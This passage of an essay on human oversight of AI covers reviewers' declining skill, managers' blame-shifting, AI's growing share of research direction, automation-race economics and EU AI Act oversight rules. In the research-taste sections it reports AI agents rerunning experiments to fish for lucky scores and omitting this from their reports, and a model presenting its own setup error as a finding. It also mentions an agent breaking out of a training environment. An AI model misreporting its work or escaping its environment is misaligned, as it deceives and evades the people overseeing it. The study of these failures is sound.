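Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the users into six patterns. Average scores were between 65 and 86 percent in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and between 24 and 39 percent in the other three. But people chose their own pattern, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The AI group also had only about 26 people, so some patterns include just a few.

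Other experiments have found that AI can either help or harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test. A study session on its own raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such trials and reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, help from AI improved results at the time but worsened them afterwards, mostly for people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

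*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who used AI to practise more rather than less. If so, a firm could choose people to check AI's work by testing them without AI, though testing wouldn't teach them the skill.

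#### Losing a skill one already has

It is harder to show that experts get worse. Surveys find that heavy AI users report or display weaker critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, a survey taken at one time can't show that anybody's skill declined. People who find critical thinking difficult may simply use more AI.

The best-known evidence of a decline in skill is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. After clinics there introduced AI that points out possible growths, their doctors found growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without AI than they had before. These were experienced doctors doing their ordinary work, which makes the result more worrying than a poor test score. But the study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of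 the difference.

Mitchell and her co-authors think the problem is general and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and control rooms in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about its current state when they suddenly have to take over.

They add that careless review could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review even less careful. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave better ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which makes this plausible. Nobody has yet shown this whole cycle in a deployed agent.

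Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That difference is fair, but if Anthropic's reading of its February data is right, some people are adapting, and those with the most practice interrupt the most. Neither that data nor the learning trial, in which programmers had 35 minutes with an assistant, shows what several years of overseeing agents does to a person's judgement.

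### Whose mistake it was

People who can judge the work may not think it is their job to do so. In July 2026, HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reported that managers review AI's work less carefully once they think of the AI as a coworker. The consulting firm BCG, whose staff helped run the research, similarly reported in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was an "employee".

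The March 2026 draft of the paper supports a narrower claim. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and analysed results from 813 who completed an experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that they came from an AI tool, others from a human employee called Alex, and others from an AI employee called ALEX-3.

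Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main results. It did make a difference to those whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, which was true of 23 percent of the managers surveyed:

| Managers at firms with AI agents on the chart | Work from an "AI tool" | Change when it came from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07 |
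| Asked for another review, when asking could cost them money | 50% | up 22 points |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

These managers checked less well and were more likely to ask someone else to check too. If the next reviewer does the same, several people can sign a document without any of them reading it properly. The "human employee" label didn't have this effect, so supervising a subordinate isn't enough to explain it.

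This result comes from one fairly small subgroup in one experiment. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from firms that put AI on the chart, there were only about 60 of them for each label. Those firms are also larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but the finding needs repeating. The accuracy scores are arguably more striking than the effect of the label. The score combines how many errors a manager found with how often she flagged something that was fine. It averaged under 0.5 even when managers thought they were checking the output of a tool.

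Garicano argues that people will keep authority because they have something to lose, and the shift in responsibility matters for that argument. When the researchers asked one manager about an AI's mistakes, she said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The law may still hold her to account, but the prospect of blame makes her check carefully only if she expects to be the one blamed.

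### What might keep people able to check

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, from compulsory breaks to software that asks the reviewer what would change her mind. Most come from research on older kinds of automation, and few have a track record with AI agents. Some deal directly with the failures above:

- *Planted errors.* A firm slips known mistakes into the work and counts how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 10 out of 50, it has an estimate of Aghion and Tirole's *E* for mistakes of that kind, and can stop treating their signatures as a safeguard.
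- *Judging first.* The reviewer writes down her own view before she sees the AI's. This keeps her from simply agreeing, but it takes almost as long as working without AI, so it suits a small sample or a very important decision.
- *Separate roles.* The person who approves the work shouldn't be the one who gains from its approval, and her employer shouldn't judge her by how much she gets through.
- *Unaided practice.* People regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that somebody still knows how.

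Having people do some tasks by hand, so that they stay able to judge AI's work, can reduce their output substantially. Suppose AI does tasks that used to take a person an hour each, and she spends six minutes checking each one. She gets through ten an hour. If she does one task in twenty by hand instead, the average task takes her 8.7 minutes, and she gets through about seven an hour, almost a third fewer.

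Wiles and colleagues suggest making one person responsible for each AI agent's work and setting standards for how thoroughly she must review it before passing it on. That fits Garicano's argument and would cost less than regular unaided practice. But if she can't tell good work from bad, the firm will have someone to blame without having a better check on the work.

Anthropic draws a different lesson from its data and advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. Its experiment is good evidence for that advice, at least for commands that an automated check can recognise as dangerous. Cases are harder when nobody has written down what a mistake would look like. Firms can't plant errors that they don't know how to recognise, so a reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss others that matter more.

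## Who sets direction where AI already does most of the work

A reviewer needs to know what the work is for to recognise a mistake that nobody listed in advance. That knowledge is part of *direction-setting*, which means choosing which goals and problems to pursue and judging which results to trust. If people keep this role after AI has taken over the rest, they could do only a tiny share of the tasks and still be in control. AI companies are a good place to look for evidence because their staff have handed an unusually large part of their work to AI.

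### Engineers who no longer write the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a company where the human share of one important task is already small. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025.)

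Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in useful work. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that code, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are presumably not typing 60 percent more than they used to. The remainder includes code that other software generated and lines whose author the company's records don't identify.

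A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff gives a lower estimate. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some randomised evidence comes from outside the company, though it compares two models rather than AI with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR chose the task and the measure of success, so the pilot shows how much faster people with the newer model can pursue an aim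 that somebody else has set.

#### Where the time goes

Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading her colleagues' changes would need a full eight-hour day to read eight times as much with the same care. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

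In April 2026, one engineer oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If the fixes were spread evenly over the month's 22 working days, that was about 36 a day. The engineer could tell from the error count whether the fixes worked as a group, but not whether any one of them had caused a different problem.

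Anthropic imagines people spending most of their time setting direction, which it puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. The staff's estimate of their output suggests that they weren't yet doing so in March. Suppose setting direction is 5 percent of the work. If AI did the other 95 percent without supervision, output per person would be 20 times as high. For output to be only four times as high, as the staff estimated, people would have to spend nearly 13 minutes supervising each hour's worth of automated work, which would put 80 percent of their working time into supervision and 20 percent into direction. Alternatively, AI may have done much less than 95 percent of the work. In either case, the staff would have spent most of their time on something other than setting direction.

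People supervising work on this scale can still lose track of what is going on. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### What the staff kept for themselves

Junior staff at Anthropic get instructions such as "fix the export button". With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic thinks Claude can now do the first two kinds of work but is still much worse than people at the third.

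In August 2025, when its models were weaker, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Most kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, along with decisions that required knowledge of the organisation or "taste". They gave Claude work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring. One person said they were less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was.

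So the boundary depended partly on what people liked doing, and several people expected it to move. The company's usage records suggest that it was already moving. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. Over the same period, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of times a person spoke to Claude in a session fell by a third. These are shares and averages, so people may have done as much planning as before and started to consult Claude about it.

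The survey has obvious weaknesses. Staff answered under their own names, to an employer that makes the product, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply. Staff also had a motive to believe that the work they had kept was the work that needed judgement. But some also worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, which is unflattering to the company. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever "in the dangerous way", the kind that only someone with experience would know to refuse.

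### Testing the next step

For its 2026 report, Anthropic tried to measure part of the judgement that people still exercised. It searched real Claude Code sessions from January to March and found 129 moments when a researcher pursued an idea that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models each session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

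The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than the company's researchers. In another 127 moments, reported in a footnote, the researcher's move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion in more than half of them only if researchers chose badly over two thirds of the time, which is presumably not the case at a leading AI company.

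The judge could also see how the researcher's choices turned out. They led to a detour in the first set and presumably went well in the second. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge could see no bad consequences from them. This hindsight would raise Claude's score in the first set and may lower it in the second.

AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The 20 percent result partly eases this concern, because a judge that always favoured Claude would have done so there too. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, since hindsight affects both models. But with 129 moments, chance could move each figure by about 8 points either way.

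How much Claude's judgement helps a researcher depends on her own judgement. She doesn't know in advance which of her ideas will be detours. If she can recognise a better idea, she gains by asking Claude every time and can ignore its bad suggestions. If she can't, and follows Claude's advice anyway, she avoids some detours but gives up many of her own best ideas.

All of these decisions also came after the researcher had chosen what to investigate, so the test measures how well Claude continues an investigation and provides little evidence about whether it would have chosen the right one.

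### When people choose only the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents ran a whole research project. They worked on an AI safety problem, which is whether a weaker supervisor can reliably train a stronger model. Researchers want to know this because AI is becoming more capable than the people who supervise it, and they study it by using a weak AI model as the supervisor in place of a human.

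The project measured how much of a performance gap each method closed. The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, which would be a score of 64.6 in this example. The agents closed 97 percent, which would be 79.4.

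The agents used about $18,000 of computing power and worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working 40-hour weeks would put in 80. But a company can add agents much faster than it can hire researchers, so it would have this advantage in hours in practice too.

The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic calls direction-setting the only meaningful role a human played. Setting direction took a small share of the hours, but it gave people a large share of the control because the scoring rules defined what counted as progress. Without those rules, the agents could have spent 800 hours on something else.

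The result also shows why people have to keep thinking about the aim after they have set it. The project was almost a complete success by its scoring rules, but the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic deploys. People had to judge separately whether the project had helped with the problem they cared about, because the score didn't measure that.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it gains when readers believe Claude can do most of a researcher's job. It also warns publicly that AI could soon build its own successors, and examples of rapid progress make that warning more persuasive. Both incentives are reasons to be cautious about its choice of examples, though a company that only wanted to impress readers would probably not have published the 20 percent figure.

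### Choosing the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test of research taste that doesn't come from a company selling the models. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a problem in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same in every run, so better programming can't explain a better score.

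Twenty-four recruited experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The main measure is how much of that time the model needs to match the expert. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, equivalent to matching 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. The score could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

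These results are strong evidence against the idea that people will keep the job of designing experiments because machines lack taste. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring speed, has doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating. The tasks were also unusually tidy, because the models could check each attempt against a score that closely tracked the final one, which researchers at the frontier can rarely do.

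Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much seeing the scoring method mattered by hiding it on four tasks. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which put the model well behind the experts instead of slightly ahead. That comparison is unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores. Four tasks are also too few to rule out chance. Still, the models did better when people had already defined what counted as success, and defining success is part of setting direction.

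They also looked for new ideas in 540 solutions that the models had submitted as their best, and found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The experts' solutions had no new components either. Of these, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined existing methods, and 8 percent changed one of the methods they borrowed. Tasks of this length therefore provide no evidence that invention is a lasting human advantage.

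### Judging which results to trust

The experts did have one clear advantage in *TasteVal*. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores by chance. The best experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

This weakness did much more harm in a test where AI agents had to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to have agents discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time. The best result was 15 percent of the improvement in the recent paper, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training.

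Both models suggested in their reports that they had done better, but they had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. Fable 5's notes described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its reruns. Anyone who directed research using these reports would still have chosen the direction, but she would have relied on information the agents had selected and put more money into a method that didn't work.

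Researchers at Epoch found a similar problem in ordinary office work. In October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks based on their own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The models were good at suggesting research directions and worse at turning them into experiments.

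In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who knew how the experiment worked might have caught the mistake in a minute, but one who read only the conclusion would have believed the false finding and perhaps commissioned a follow-up study.

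Hong reported another round in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The best model, Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, while the leading models a month before scored 65 percent. A report that gets its main finding wrong may meet most of the standards and still be useless, so neither score means that AI can do that share of Epoch's work.

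Epoch has handed one task over to AI since it began these tests. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers removed chart-making from the test and partly automated it. They still decide what a chart should show.

### When experts disagree about the right direction

It's harder to test whether AI can choose a good problem, because experts often disagree about which problems are good. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics that had an important question and a convincing way to answer it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which.

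GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten his more often than not, though Snyder had to make his designs work with real data, and some of his papers are decades old. But when graders judged the value of the research questions themselves, they mostly preferred Snyder's.

This looks like the division of work that Anthropic describes, with AI better at the method and people better at the aim, although the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers offer two explanations. The models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or there may be no objective quality to learn, with people valuing a question partly because a person chose to ask it. In the second case, choosing questions would resemble Imas's relational work, which stays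 human because people want humans to do it.

AI safety researchers don't agree with each other much more. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals, with experienced researchers judging which was better in each pair. At first their ratings matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their ratings, and Anthropic kept only the cases where they felt confident. It estimated that another researcher would agree with 77 percent of the final choices. Fable 5 agreed with 60 percent, just over a third of the way from chance to the estimate for a human researcher.

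The selection makes the test more reliable but less like the decisions that matter most. A research director has to use her own judgement mainly when experienced colleagues disagree about which proposal is better, and the test leaves out most of those cases.

### Outside the AI companies

Epoch and the two political scientists don't sell AI models, but their tests measure what AI can do when researchers give it a task, not who decides what happens in a business where agents already do most of the work. To find that out, researchers would have to follow projects from start to finish in, say, an insurance company, and record who first proposed each goal, how often a person redirected the agents, and whether the manager who approved the result could explain it. None of the evidence here comes from such a study of a firm outside the AI industry.

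Some evidence bears indirectly on who sets direction. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users. A third thought AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent thought it could handle 60 to 90 percent, and about 4 percent thought it could do their whole job. Together, about half of users think AI can handle at least 30 percent of their tasks, which is a weaker claim than the headline. The survey also measures what people think Claude could do, not who would choose the aims if it did. Wiles and colleagues found that managers checked documents poorly, which hints at limited understanding, but the documents came from an experiment rather than the managers' own firms.

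Figures on spending have the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day to run agents. A researcher could use that much whether she chose each project carefully or approved whatever the agents proposed.

Anthropic's example may understate or overstate how hard it is for people at other companies to stay in control. Its engineers understand AI far better than most managers do, and they can run a program to see whether it works. Both should make it easier for them to stay in control than for an insurer's staff. But they have also handed over more of their work. An insurer that uses AI only for routine letters may have no trouble keeping its managers in charge, at least until AI agents start to plan the business.

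### A lasting role or the next skill

Anthropic interprets its own evidence in two ways. The cautious interpretation is that AI never develops good research taste, so people keep choosing the problems and each person directs far more work. The other is that AI lacks this taste only for now and will acquire it, just as it became able to explain jokes.

The trend supports the second reading, at least for choosing experiments, and there is a plausible mechanism for it. Each time a researcher redirects Claude and the session goes better, she leaves a record of a good decision and the situation that called for it. The 129 detours are a small collection of such records. Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation through data could apply to steering a research session as well as to any other task.

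People's role may shrink even if AI doesn't have much taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could do nearly all the work of advancing AI while people still had the rare big ideas. People would keep the most admired part of the job but have little influence over what happened in the years between those ideas.

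The first reading is strongest for a different part of direction-setting, judging whether an experiment will teach us anything. The answer usually arrives within days or months, so AI can learn from it. But whether we should be working on something at all depends partly on what people want. An AI system might predict very accurately which project a research director would choose, but accuracy alone wouldn't entitle it to choose for her, just as predicting someone's vote doesn't entitle a pollster to cast it.

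This gives people a reason to keep choosing the aims, but comparative advantage won't ensure that they do. When Anthropic calls research taste an area of human comparative advantage "for now", it seems to mean that people are still better at it. In the strict sense of the term, people could keep the work even after AI became better at it, provided the computing power was worth more elsewhere. But choosing what to do takes very little computing power compared with doing it. At *TasteVal*'s prices, replacing the expert saves almost $9,000 a run, and the firm would give up hardly any engineering work in exchange.

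People can also lose much of their control over a choice that is formally theirs. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, because Claude has made it so easy to start new ones. Suppose a team has 200 possible projects and time to consider ten. If Claude draws up the shortlist, the team leader still makes the final decision, but Claude has ruled out 95 percent of the options before she sees them. She could read a random sample of the rejected projects to find out what she is missing. She could also write down what she wants before she sees the list.

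A researcher who sets every goal for a hundred agents still works within a programme that her company's executives and investors have chosen. If these few people each direct more work than before, they gain a great deal of control over what AI becomes.

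## Whether competition and law keep people in the decision

The executives and investors who choose an AI company's research programme also choose how many decisions to leave to people. Every firm that uses AI faces a similar choice. Even a person who would make a decision better than AI, or who has a better claim to make it, will only get to do so if the firm is willing to wait for her.

A firm that waits for people to make decisions can lose business to competitors that don't. Suppose two lenders each have loan officers who take a day to decide on an application. If one lender lets AI decide in a minute, it saves on pay and attracts customers who want an immediate answer. If the other does the same, customers again divide evenly between them. Both lenders now have lower costs, but perhaps nobody at either can explain why applicants are rejected. Borrowers and the public bear most of the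 loss of that explanation, so neither lender has much reason to consider it.

### A model of an automation race

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar problem, though it concerns consumer demand rather than control. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, so every firm in the sector sells less. The firm keeps all the wage savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

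If a worker's wage is $100, the paper's illustrative values imply that AI does her task for $30, so replacing her saves $70. She gets back 30 percent of her lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. Replacing her therefore costs the sector 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that replaced her loses $5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $30.

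Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms and *k* how quickly the difficulty rises, each firm makes the most profit by automating a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the firms together would make the most if each automated only

(s − ℓ)/k.

The table uses the values above and sets *k* at $100.

| Firms in the sector | Tasks each firm automates | Extra profit per $100 of original wages |
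|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | almost nothing |

A monopolist stops at 35 percent because it bears the whole loss of sales. Seven competing firms continue to 65 percent and lose almost three quarters of the extra profit they could have made. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so foreseeing the problem doesn't help them avoid it.

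If AI also produces more than the worker it replaces, the race gets worse. Each firm automates further, hoping to take customers from the others, but when they all do, nobody gains any. The lenders who switched to one-minute decisions were in the same position.

A tax of $30 on each automated task would bring the seven firms back to 35 percent, because each would then pay for the sales it costs its rivals. A tax on profits or a universal basic income wouldn't, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task.

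The model's result depends on the lost spending not returning to the same firms. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit in the sector. If they spent some, the gap would narrow. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Once AI is cheap and easy enough to install, full automation maximises even the firms' joint profit.

#### From lost sales to lost control

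The model applies to human control by analogy. A firm that removes a slow human decision keeps the time it saves, while other people bear much of the harm from weaker control. If that harm behaves like lost sales in the model, each firm will remove more human decisions than is best for everyone.

The analogy fails on who bears the harm. In the model, the harm falls on other firms in the sector, so a monopolist restrains itself. A lender with no rivals would still not bear the harm to the borrowers it wrongly refused. Less competition would relieve the pressure to decide quickly, but it wouldn't make the lender take that harm into account.

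Losses of control may also add up less evenly than lost sales. Removing one of five reviewers might make no difference, while removing the last one might leave nobody who could stop the process. But a firm's owners want control over their own company, so they have a reason to have people make some decisions even if nobody else benefits.

### What makes a human decision worth paying for

Firms will give up some competitive advantage for human decisions that protect them from serious failures. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Companies can therefore slow down despite competition, at least after an alarming failure of their own.

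Liability can give firms a reason to prevent harm to other people as well. Like the tax in the model, it makes the firm pay for costs it would otherwise leave to others. Suppose a loan officer's decision costs the lender $20 more than AI's and prevents an average of $35 of harm, of which $5 would fall on the lender. The lender lets AI decide. If courts made it pay for more than $20 of the $35, it would do better to keep the officer.

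For liability to work, borrowers have to find out that the lender treated them wrongly, prove it, and think it worth suing. Many small harms never reach a court. Liability also encourages lenders to do whatever reduces payouts, which may not be careful review. If a loan officer's signature protects the lender in court, the lender will pay for the signature, even though she may be able to provide the same protection by signing after ten seconds as after an hour of review.

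Customers may also pay for human decisions, but only if they can tell who decided. A customer who meets her banker in person has a fair idea of how much he knows about her application, but if she applies online, she has to rely on what the bank tells her.

As AI gets more reliable, both pressures probably weaken. If AI made a tenth as many mistakes, the loan officer would prevent only $3.50 of harm but still cost $20, and even a lender that bore all the harm would let AI decide. That may be the right result if only the number of mistakes matters. But some borrowers may want a person to decide for the moral reasons Susskind describes, and the public may want a say in who gets credit. The lender won't take either wish into account unless somebody pays for it or the law requires it.

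### A person present and a person who can refuse

A law that requires human decisions can stop firms from racing to replace people if it applies to every firm, because then no firm gains by going first. But a law that only requires a person to be present does not guarantee her enough time, enough knowledge or the power to refuse.

If the law requires only that a person sign off on each decision, firms will compete to use as little of that person's time as possible. At $40 an hour, a loan officer's signature costs $4 if she spends six minutes on the application and 40 cents if she spends 36 seconds. A firm that gives its officer six minutes is then at a disadvantage, as it was before the law.

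#### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act asks for more than presence. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

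- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt.

The firm that uses the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

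These rules cover knowledge and the power to refuse fairly well, but they cover time less well because neither list includes it. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 36 seconds per case, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. But *Article 26* also leaves the firm free to organise its own resources for oversight. A lender with 800 applications a day could appoint one well-trained officer with full authority to reject any of them and claim to have complied, even though it would need ten officers to give each application six minutes.

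The power to refuse could also exist only on paper. The law gives a loan officer authority over the system, but if her employer judges her by how many loans she processes, every rejection that takes an hour to justify counts against her.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a mistaken identification in those fields can deprive someone of their freedom.

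Outside that case, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. This is probably wise, because people do badly when they have to approve a long series of actions. But it also means Article 14 reserves very few decisions for people. It deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and leaves the aims to the firm, so a lender could comply fully and still let AI propose its entire lending strategy.

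#### When the rules apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. That date is sixteen months later than the original one.

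The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards could settle whether 36 seconds is enough.

The same regulation weakened a related duty. Firms previously had to *ensure* that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to *support* the development of that understanding. The change helps small firms, many of which use AI only for simple things, but it makes it easier for a firm to offer a course without checking whether anyone learned from it. Article 26 still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

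### Whether required oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers. Before agencies relied on human oversight, he wanted them to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

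Later evidence mostly supports his first point. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, professional testers refused only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. If two such reviewers had to approve each command, as Article 14 requires for remote identification, about 75 percent would still get through, even if their mistakes were independent. A second reviewer adds little if neither is good at noticing errors, though people may be much better at checking faces than commands.

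It may also get harder to pay people to check carefully. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who show that effective oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to reward as AI gets more reliable. A made-up example shows one reason. Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $10 worth of effort, and her employer finds out about a skipped check only if a mistake gets through. A $100 penalty for missing a mistake is enough to make checking worth her while if AI is wrong once in 10 cases, but the penalty has to be $10,000 if AI is wrong once in 1,000.

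Most reviewers also care about doing their job well, so they don't need the full penalty. An employer can reduce the penalty needed by planting errors. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, about $200 is enough.

None of this tests a legal duty in force. Such a test would be useful because, on automation bias, Article 14 of the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, and a tired reviewer may know about the bias and still approve too much. From December 2027, regulators could plant errors at lenders and employers and publish how many these firms' overseers catch, which would come close to the evidence Green asked for.

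### The proposals of late 2026

#### Burnham's Manchester Compact

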